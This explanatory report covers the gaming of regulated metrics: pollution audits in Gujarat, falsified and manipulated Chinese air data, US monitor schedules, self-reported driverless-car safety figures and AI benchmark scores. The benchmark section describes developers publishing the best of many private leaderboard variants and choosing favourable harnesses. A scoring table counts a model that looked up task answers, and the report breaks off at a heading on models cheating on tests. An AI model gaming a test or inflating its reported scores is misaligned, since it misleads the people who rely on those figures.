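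In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The firms' honesty therefore depended on who hired, paid and checked them, and the new system did not simply attract better auditors. The choice of evaluator also seemed to affect the energy savings found in California, but nobody had assigned the evaluators there at random.

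### Which factories polluted less

The factories under the new system also polluted less. Their readings in the final survey were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

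The average also depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories had cut their pollution while the others had changed little, as one would expect from the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in under 10 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where it was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties.

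Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Why the parts can't be separated

Each factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so comparing the two groups gives only their combined effect. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably fail alone. An auditor with a higher fee but no backchecks could keep the extra money and invent the readings. An auditor who faced backchecks but needed factories to hire him would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the old dishonesty came from letting factories choose and pay their auditors, and how much from the small chance of being caught.

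The higher fee probably had little effect by itself. It was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but a proper audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more than a made-up one. The average auditor would have earned most by taking the fee and making up the figures, so the risk of a backcheck must have had some influence.

The accuracy bonus is easier to assess because it started a year after the other parts. Auditors' readings under the new system had drifted down during 2009, presumably because the factories were polluting less. At the start of 2010 they jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while readings under the old system did not. The bonus is the most likely cause, but two other changes could have contributed. Auditors saw a demonstration of how the formula scored their first-year readings, and the researchers drew new assignments for the second year.

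### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in January 2015. According to *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, a note by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, the new scheme combined random allocation of auditors with a predetermined fee and rechecks. Since March 2015 software has assigned the auditors, so board officials have no say in who audits a factory. J-PAL's account of the statewide scheme does not mention an accuracy bonus.

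The best evidence on how the scheme worked afterwards is discouraging. *Other important issues* (2022), a chapter by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that auditors' chimney readings did not match those from the board's inspections and from online monitors. The chapter does not give the size or direction of the differences, and emissions vary from day to day, so the mismatch does not prove that auditors had gone back to inventing figures. But the board had not questioned auditors about missing data, and the public could not see the reports.

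The board was also short of staff to visit factories and recheck readings, though random assignment needs only software. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits under the main air, water and hazardous waste laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples the board analysed rose only from 19,567 to 24,542, so samples per permit fell from about 2.1 to 0.8.

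In 2025 the national government issued Environment Audit Rules, which assign work to registered auditors at random (Govindarajan, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). In December 2026 India Briefing's *India’s Environment Audit Rules* (2026) was still advising businesses on how to prepare for them. The new audits are meant to supplement monitoring by the state boards, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, but that monitoring may be weak. In neighbouring Maharashtra, inspection visits between 2017 and 2022 fell short of requirements by 53 to 68 per cent, as National Herald's *CAG flags 'systemic failures' within Maharashtra Pollution Control Board* reported.

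Random assignment has outlasted the experiment and spread beyond Gujarat. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the backchecks, so it is unknown whether auditors in Gujarat still report as accurately as they did in 2010. Duflo and colleagues had warned that results might weaken over a longer period, for example if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

### Clean-air days in China

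In Gujarat the factories paid for the readings, whereas in China local governments reported on air quality for which they were accountable. From 2000 large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, and a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day". From 2003 one criterion for a national environmental award was that at least 80 per cent of a city's days were blue sky days, or 292 days in a 365-day year. The government raised this to 85 per cent, or 311 days, in 2007. Lowering a day's index from 101 to 100 therefore gave a city another blue sky day, but a reduction from 180 to 120 did not.

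*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a study of 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009, found a significant break in the reported values at 100. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) applied a similar test to PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) readings from 2001 to 2010 and found a break at the cutoff in about half the cities.

Ghanem and Zhang found that suspicious readings were most common on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect, which suggests manipulation. A city could also produce a break in its readings at the limit honestly, by ordering factories to close on days when it expected to be just over, but it would then have no reason to favour days when an anomaly was hard to detect.

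The test would also miss a city that took 10 per cent off every reading, because its data would show no break. The share of cities that manipulated their data could therefore be more than half. The test doesn't measure how far the average reading was from the truth.

In 2015 China's environment ministry said that some local officials had tampered with or made up figures, and it announced a two-year investigation, according to state media reports cited by Dialogue Earth (2015). The ministry alleged falsification directly, whereas the statistical tests show only that it is likely.

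### Monitors that report to the centre

From about 2012, China automated its pollution monitoring stations in stages. The new stations sent their readings directly to the central government, which made it much harder for local officials to alter them. Stations were automated on different dates, which allowed Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, to compare readings just before and after the change at 654 stations. Traffic and industrial activity should change little from one day to the next, so a sudden jump in readings on the day of the switch, repeated across many cities, most likely comes from the change in measurement.

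Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent as soon as the readings were automated, and stayed higher. If the automated readings are right, the old figures were on average about a quarter too low, since a station that now reported 135 would previously have reported 100. Satellite measurements showed no change in actual pollution, according to a summary from Greenstone and colleagues.

Greenstone and colleagues found that richer cities were less likely to have underreported pollution, while more polluted cities, which had more to hide, were more likely to have done so. New equipment can give higher readings than old equipment even if nobody has cheated, but that kind of error should not depend on a city's wealth.

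The false readings had also apparently led residents to protect themselves too little, because they thought the air was cleaner than it was. After automation, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20 per cent.

### How cities got round the new monitors

An automated monitor can still give a false reading if someone changes the air that reaches it. In 2016 environmental officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the intakes of monitors, so a working data link sent the centre readings of filtered air. A court convicted several of the officials the following year.

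Local officials can also try to win over the people who run the equipment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studied cities where outside firms with no local base took over the monitoring stations. The assignment of firms was unrelated to a city's economy or environment, so cities could not pick a lenient one. Instead, cities signed other contracts with their assigned firm. These contracts became more common where local officials were still eligible for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing.

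A drop at that moment suggests that the contracts bought favourable treatment, though a city might have begun a real clean-up at the same time. Satellite data could help distinguish the two. Either way, random assignment does not make a monitor independent if the body it monitors can offer it other business. A factory in Gujarat could likewise have bribed its assigned auditor, which is one reason Duflo and colleagues combined random assignment with backchecks.

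### Air quality on days without monitoring

In the United States, factories and local governments could improve the official figures without tampering with monitors, because they knew in advance when the monitors would run. Under the federal Clean Air Act, many monitors operate only one day in six, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was significantly worse on days when they were off. Lighter weekend traffic can't explain the difference, because a six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week.

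The gap was widest during periods of high pollution, when an area was most likely to break the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. Timing reductions to suit the monitoring schedule is gaming, even though the warnings are lawful and useful and the monitors correctly recorded the cleaner air. It is much as if the hypothetical clinic borrowed doctors for its announced inspection days. The American Economic Association notes that the places with the largest gaps tended to have wood-products factories or mines.

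The average gap was small, at 1.6 per cent according to Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute*, a repost of a press article. If the limit is 100 and the average on monitored days is 99, the average on other days is about 100.6 and the true average for all days is about 100.3. That area passes when it should fail, but an area well under the limit would pass anyway. The gap is much less serious than the 35 per cent jump in China.

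Some monitoring sites still run intermittently, typically once every three, six or 12 days (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). Daily monitoring would cover every day but cost more. An unannounced random schedule would also make it harder to time pollution cuts to monitoring days, as long as the local staff who run the monitors did not share the dates.

A local government that runs its own monitors might also switch one off when it expects bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) devised a test for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. The test checks whether shutdowns coincide with days when the same government has issued a pollution alert. Random breakdowns should be no more common on those days.

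In an interview with Resources, Zou described a rule that removes the reward for missing data. Under the federal Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power stations, if too much of a plant's data is missing, the EPA fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent value. If a plant usually emits 10 tons a day but recently reached 14, a missing day counts as 14. This gives the plant a reason to keep its monitor running, and Zou reports that very little data goes missing.

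## Safety figures reported by developers of driverless cars

Self-driving cars record their own driving in detail, but the recordings belong to the companies that run the cars. The public sees three kinds of figures based on them. Since 2014, companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements, the moments when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of certain crashes. Some companies also voluntarily publish comparisons with human drivers.

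Disengagement rates and crash figures have weaker formal consequences than a hospital's waiting times, because no permit depended on a set disengagement rate and no law requires a driverless car to crash less often than human drivers do. But regulators can suspend a company's permit if its cars seem unsafe, and campaigners and journalists use the figures to rank companies.

### What counted as a disengagement

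California's former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safe driving required the test driver to take over immediately. The company decided whether safety had required a takeover. If drivers took over 100 times in 100,000 miles and the company judged that 10 of those takeovers were necessary, it would report 10,000 miles per disengagement, whereas a company that counted every takeover would report 1,000.

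The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for abolishing the reports describes its old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's wording is narrower.

A company could also improve its rate by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they took over, which would make testing more dangerous.

The reports left out many miles. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That total excludes miles driven on private roads, in other states, in simulations, or with systems that a human must supervise at all times (Level 2). A company could therefore have tested its least reliable software in Arizona and brought it to California once it worked. Companies also did not have to report disengagements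 for cars running under a deployment permit, which is required for commercial service. A bill in the 2023–2024 session, summarised by LegiPlex, would have extended the reports to deployed cars, but it did not become law.

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro, a developer working with Uber, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the company may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. The rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

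### Whether disengagements track safety

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and its then rival Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dismissed the measure in 2020. Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use (Claims Journal, 2020). Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134 per cent, so he was not excusing a bad result. A DMV spokesman agreed that disengagement reports were not meant for comparing companies.

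Researchers had similar objections. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argued that without details of when and where the cars drove, the reports often could not be used to measure safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) added that the technology changes from year to year, and that the point at which a system gives up control may change too. It suggested that someone with full access to the test data could overcome some of these problems.

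Studies of the reports have produced mixed results. One study reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found a strong correlation between miles driven and accidents, but more driving means more chances to crash, so the correlation would appear even if disengagements were irrelevant. An analysis of the 2014 to 2019 reports, summarised in DEKRA's *Many Causes for Disengagement from Highly Automated Driving*, found that system-initiated disengagements fell with experience while manual ones rose slightly. Drivers may have lost confidence in the technology, or they may have learned its limits and intervened sooner, in which case the rise would be a sign of safer testing.

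In their California reports for 2022, Cruise declared about 96,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 17,000, which made Cruise look more than five times as good. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two companies' driverless cars in San Francisco with human drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Anyone who had used the disengagement rate to choose the safer company would probably have chosen wrongly, although the comparison covers only two companies and Cruise's record only about three-quarters of a million miles.

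### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For a car that drives itself, they must report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or property damage above a set amount. For Level 2 systems, a tow-away or property damage alone does not require a report.

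How a company classifies its system affects which crashes it must report. NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as fully automated and vice versa, and it is working with them to correct the records.

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars travelled. A firm with 40 crashes in 20 million miles has a much better record than one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, but the federal data show only the number of crashes.

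Companies also differ in how many of their own crashes they learn about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may learn of an airbag deployment within minutes, while another may have to rely on a complaint from the owner, who may never make one. The better-informed company then appears to have more crashes. NHTSA requires companies to pass on new information they receive, but not to seek it out.

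Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. For years Tesla had its written accounts withheld, while Waymo's were public. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports make recent figures look better than they are, even when the delay is unintentional.

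### How the choice of roads changes a crash rate

Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads. The rates in the table are invented.

| Driver | Crashes per million miles, motorways | Crashes per million miles, other roads | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.10 |
| System as good as humans | 1.0 | 4.0 | 90% | 1.30 |
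| System 20% worse than humans | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.56 |
| City taxi as good as humans | – | 4.0 | 0% | 4.00 |

The system in the second row appears 58 per cent safer than the average human, although it is no safer on either type of road. The third-row system is less safe on both and still appears about 50 per cent safer. The city taxi appears 29 per cent more dangerous only because it never uses the easiest roads. As in laboratory tests of car emissions, favourable conditions improve the result even if every measurement is correct.

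A fair comparison uses the same mix of roads for human drivers as for the system. With 90 per cent motorway driving, humans would have 1.3 crashes per million miles, and the third system's rate of 1.56 is 20 per cent higher than that.

### Tesla's and Waymo's comparisons

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures for Autopilot, its Level 2 system, which people use mostly on motorways. For the last quarter of 2020 it reported one crash per 3.45 million miles with Autopilot on, against one per 484,000 miles for all American cars. That makes Autopilot look about seven times as safe. But Teslas driven without Autopilot or the car's active safety features had one crash per 1.27 million miles, which is 2.6 times as good as the average, and Autopilot can't explain that part of the gap. The cars were newer than average, and Tesla defined a crash differently.

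Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure included all crashes reported to the police. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. Tesla's definition would lower the rate for the third system in the table from 1.56 to 0.28. That system is worse than human drivers on every road, but it would seem 11 times as safe when compared with the human rate of 3.1.

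Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to adjust Tesla's safety figures for road type and the age of drivers. After the adjustment, the apparent advantage of Teslas driven with Autopilot over those driven without it largely disappeared. He had to estimate the adjustments from other sources because Tesla had not released its own data.

Tesla answers some of the criticism in its published notes. It says it counts a crash if Autopilot was on within five seconds of impact, that restraints deploy in nearly all crashes above about 12 miles per hour, and that it includes crashes that were another driver's fault. These rules are reasonable, though the federal order uses 30 seconds rather than five, and none of them corrects for the mix of roads. In November 2025 Tesla began to publish separate rates for major and minor collisions under its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving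 (Supervised), with a fuller account of its method. All such figures measure the software together with the person supervising it, so a regulator can't use them to determine how the software would perform alone.

Waymo's figures cover cars with nobody at the wheel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, summarises two peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes per mile than the human benchmark, and 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. A later paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

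Unlike Tesla's early reports, these papers apply similar crash definitions to both sides. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they also adjust the human figures for road type, vehicle type and unreported crashes. Adjusting for unreported crashes is necessary because Waymo has to report minor crashes that two human drivers might settle between themselves, but it gives the analyst some discretion. If Waymo has one injury crash per million miles and police records show two for humans, Waymo's rate is 50 per cent lower. If the analyst assumes that a third of human injury crashes go unreported, the human rate becomes three and Waymo's is 67 per cent lower.

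How safe a driverless car appears also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said it wanted a benchmark that reflected a "nominal safe driver". A benchmark based on all drivers is easier to beat because it includes drunk and reckless ones, but it may be the right one for judging what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic.

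A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles addressed another objection, that Waymo's new cars should not be compared with old ones. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent against drivers of the latest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. People seeking compensation file these claims, so Waymo has less control over their number than over its own crash reports.

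The main weakness of the evidence on Waymo's safety is that much of it comes from the company itself. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) accepts that an operator may be the only one with the mileage records needed for a proper comparison, and asks for transparent methods and independent replication where possible. Waymo wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory set of measures, and that comparisons with humans were one of many methods it used.

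Some outside evidence suggests the same thing. Chen and Shladover used mileage that the companies had filed with regulators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data. The paper describes its approach as consistent with Waymo's findings on intersections. But a mix of crash types can't show whether the total number of crashes is high or low, and the reports still come from the companies.

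It is too early to say much about deaths. Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in such rare outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles on the same streets, an equally dangerous fleet would have an 18 per cent chance of causing none over that distance.

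### Cruise's account of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials from the California DMV. The officials later said that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

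A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to deceive them. Cruise chose and paid the firm, so this conclusion deserves some caution.

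In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines came to about $2.1 million, far less than the company was spending every day. Losing its permits did much more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

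Omitting the dragging would not have changed any crash statistic, because the federal data would still contain one crash with an injured pedestrian. The omission affected only the written account, one of the fields that a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

### The rules in late 2026

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026. In place of disengagements, the DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies that test cars to report each month on system failures that made a safety driver take over, driverless cars that got stuck, hard braking and miles driven. These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August if they took effect on adoption.

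The DMV dropped the disengagement reports after the industry criticized them. Independent researchers had made the same criticisms for years, and the replacement requires more data, so there is less reason to suspect that the DMV dropped the metric just because companies disliked it.

The new rules close some gaps. A company must report a system failure even if its simulations predict that no crash would have followed. The DMV no longer has to accept a company's label of its system as Level 2, and can use demonstrations and press reports to decide whether the system is above that level. Since July, police officers have also been able to issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law, which provides a measure that the company doesn't produce.

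The reports still depend on each company's judgement, though a company now has to decide whether a malfunction caused a takeover rather than whether safety required it. If a car with working sensors misjudges a gap in traffic and the safety driver intervenes, one company may call that degraded performance and another a precaution. Companies must also give the coordinates of each failure but only the total mileage of each car. Outsiders can see how many failures happened on motorways, but not how many motorway miles the cars drove, so they can't correct for the mix of roads.

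Under the new braking rule, a company must report when a car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, but only where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more. The DMV narrowed the rule after comments, so that sensible braking would not make cars look unsafe. Developers now have a reason to keep braking just below the reporting threshold. This is an improvement if the car does it by anticipating trouble sooner, but it is dangerous if the car brakes too gently in an emergency. The reports would not reveal a cluster of stops just under 5 metres per second squared, because companies don't have to report gentler stops.

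Federal reporting rules have become looser. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most severe crashes instead of one, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. They no longer have to report minor crashes of driverless cars with less than $1,000 of damage, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). NHTSA also stopped requiring two companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. This avoids double counting but removes a chance to check one account against another. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the reporting order but complained that the order did not meaningfully address under-reporting.

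California's crash reports now follow the federal order, so they have the same exclusions. If NHTSA rescinds the order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version.

In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and make their safety more transparent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the agency announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry consortium the next month to gather data for the first federal performance standards. In a letter quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for national data-sharing and a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, possibly including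 California's new reporting rules.

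## Published test scores of AI models

The performance figures that AI developers publish mostly come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The developer often runs the test itself and makes many choices that affect the score. By contrast, police officers and insurers can record a robotaxi crash regardless of what the company reports.

Few laws or regulators set a pass mark on these tests, so most of the scores aren't regulated metrics. Developers still quote them to buyers and investors, and regulators see them too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, such results also inform the company's decisions about safety and which models to deploy.

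### The choices behind a score

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 programming tasks. The model solves 60 of them every time, 20 half the time and 20 never. With one attempt per task it should score 70 per cent. Other defensible choices give other figures:

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each of the 100 tasks | 70% |
| Three attempts at each task, counting the best | 77.5% |
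| One attempt, after dropping ten of the unsolved tasks as faulty | 77.8% |
| One attempt, failing the model on five tasks where it looked up the answer | 65% |

With three attempts and the shorter task list, the score is 86 per cent. The score also depends on the test harness, for instance on whether it lets the model run its code before submitting it. It depends on the variant too, because the developer may test a version that customers can't buy.

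Chance also affects scores. On a test of 500 tasks, a score of 80 per cent would typically vary by about 1.8 points depending on which tasks the designers included. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well, so a small choice can change the ranking on those tests.

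### Many private variants, one published score

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model has a strength π, and model i should beat model j with probability πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ). If the strengths are 3 and 1, the stronger model should win three votes in four. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time.

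*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests. It found that some developers had tested several unnamed variants at once and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google, but none to an academic laboratory.

This is selective reporting, and the amount that luck adds to the reported score can be estimated. A variant's measured score is its true level plus noise, because only a limited number of people have voted. If ten variants are equally good and the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the ten scores should be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations with two variants and about 2 with 27.

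Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how noisy the scores were. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. A developer with ten equally good variants could therefore expect to gain about 17 points by publishing only the best score.

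LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the two scores was within the expected statistical noise. Two identical models would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. But when a developer publishes only the higher score, chance tends to inflate the published result.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for twenty in their main text. LMArena called the spread in the simulation arbitrary and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The lower figure is plausible for that many votes, because quadrupling the votes halves the noise.

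LMArena added that the bias fades as new users vote. But if the early votes stay in the total, a 17-point gain from luck will still add about 8.5 points once the number of votes has doubled, and the developer may have announced its result by then. LMArena promised to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

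Variants can also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena thinks it is good if the Arena helps developers find their best model. This defence is fair if the developer releases the winning variant and voters in short anonymous contests prefer what customers will need.

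### Training on the leaderboard's own questions

Developers who connect their models directly to the Arena receive every prompt that users send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent, and that fully open-source models, which they counted separately, received 8.9 per cent. LMArena replied that the share for open models was 40.9 per cent and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama, but the researchers' figures for the two groups add up to 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

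Arena data is useful because users repeat prompts. In January 2025, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared each with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons. The copy trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent, a relative gain of 112 per cent. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 65.9, compared with 66.5 for the copy trained on no Arena data.

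LMArena pointed out that an AI model judged these comparisons, so the 112 per cent is weak evidence of how far the copy would have risen in the Arena itself. The experiment is still a clear example of a score improving on one test but not on another, though it doesn't show that Google or OpenAI trained their models this way.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as there was capacity for. It also says that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew they could test unreleased models. Small laboratories may also have entered fewer variants because they make fewer models.

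### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied on his blog, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 points on the Arena. That version ranked second, behind a Google model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

Users soon noticed that the Maverick they could download wrote differently from the experimental version on LMArena. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version had given long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version did worse in LMArena's tests than several older rivals, including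 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News.

LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "experimental" in the name of its Llama 4 entry, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. The 1,417 points were a real score, but for a model the public couldn't download. European carmakers did much the same when they taped up the seams of test cars. If Meta also chose this entry because it had scored best in private tests, part of the 1,417 was luck.

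Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was criticising much else about the company at the time, so he may not be impartial, but his account fits what happened at the Arena. Meta appears to have gamed the results by substituting one model for another, but there is no proof that it reported a number it knew to be untrue.

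### Two harnesses and two scores

The choice of harness can move a score much further than luck does, even when the tester discloses everything. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize foundation, models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's new model from September 2026 under two harnesses:

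| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes between requests. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

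OpenAI had argued for such settings two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI blamed the low score on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves. Customers use the model with its memory intact, so a buyer has good reason to prefer the higher figure.

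ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every developer's models, which makes it better for comparing them. It also believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under this harness. ARC Prize now publishes both results, each labeled.

Scores are sometimes reported without their harness labels. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra featured the 99.9 per cent score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness. That is still eight times Sol's score, but the mixed comparison makes it almost thirteen times.

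### When the model cheats on the test

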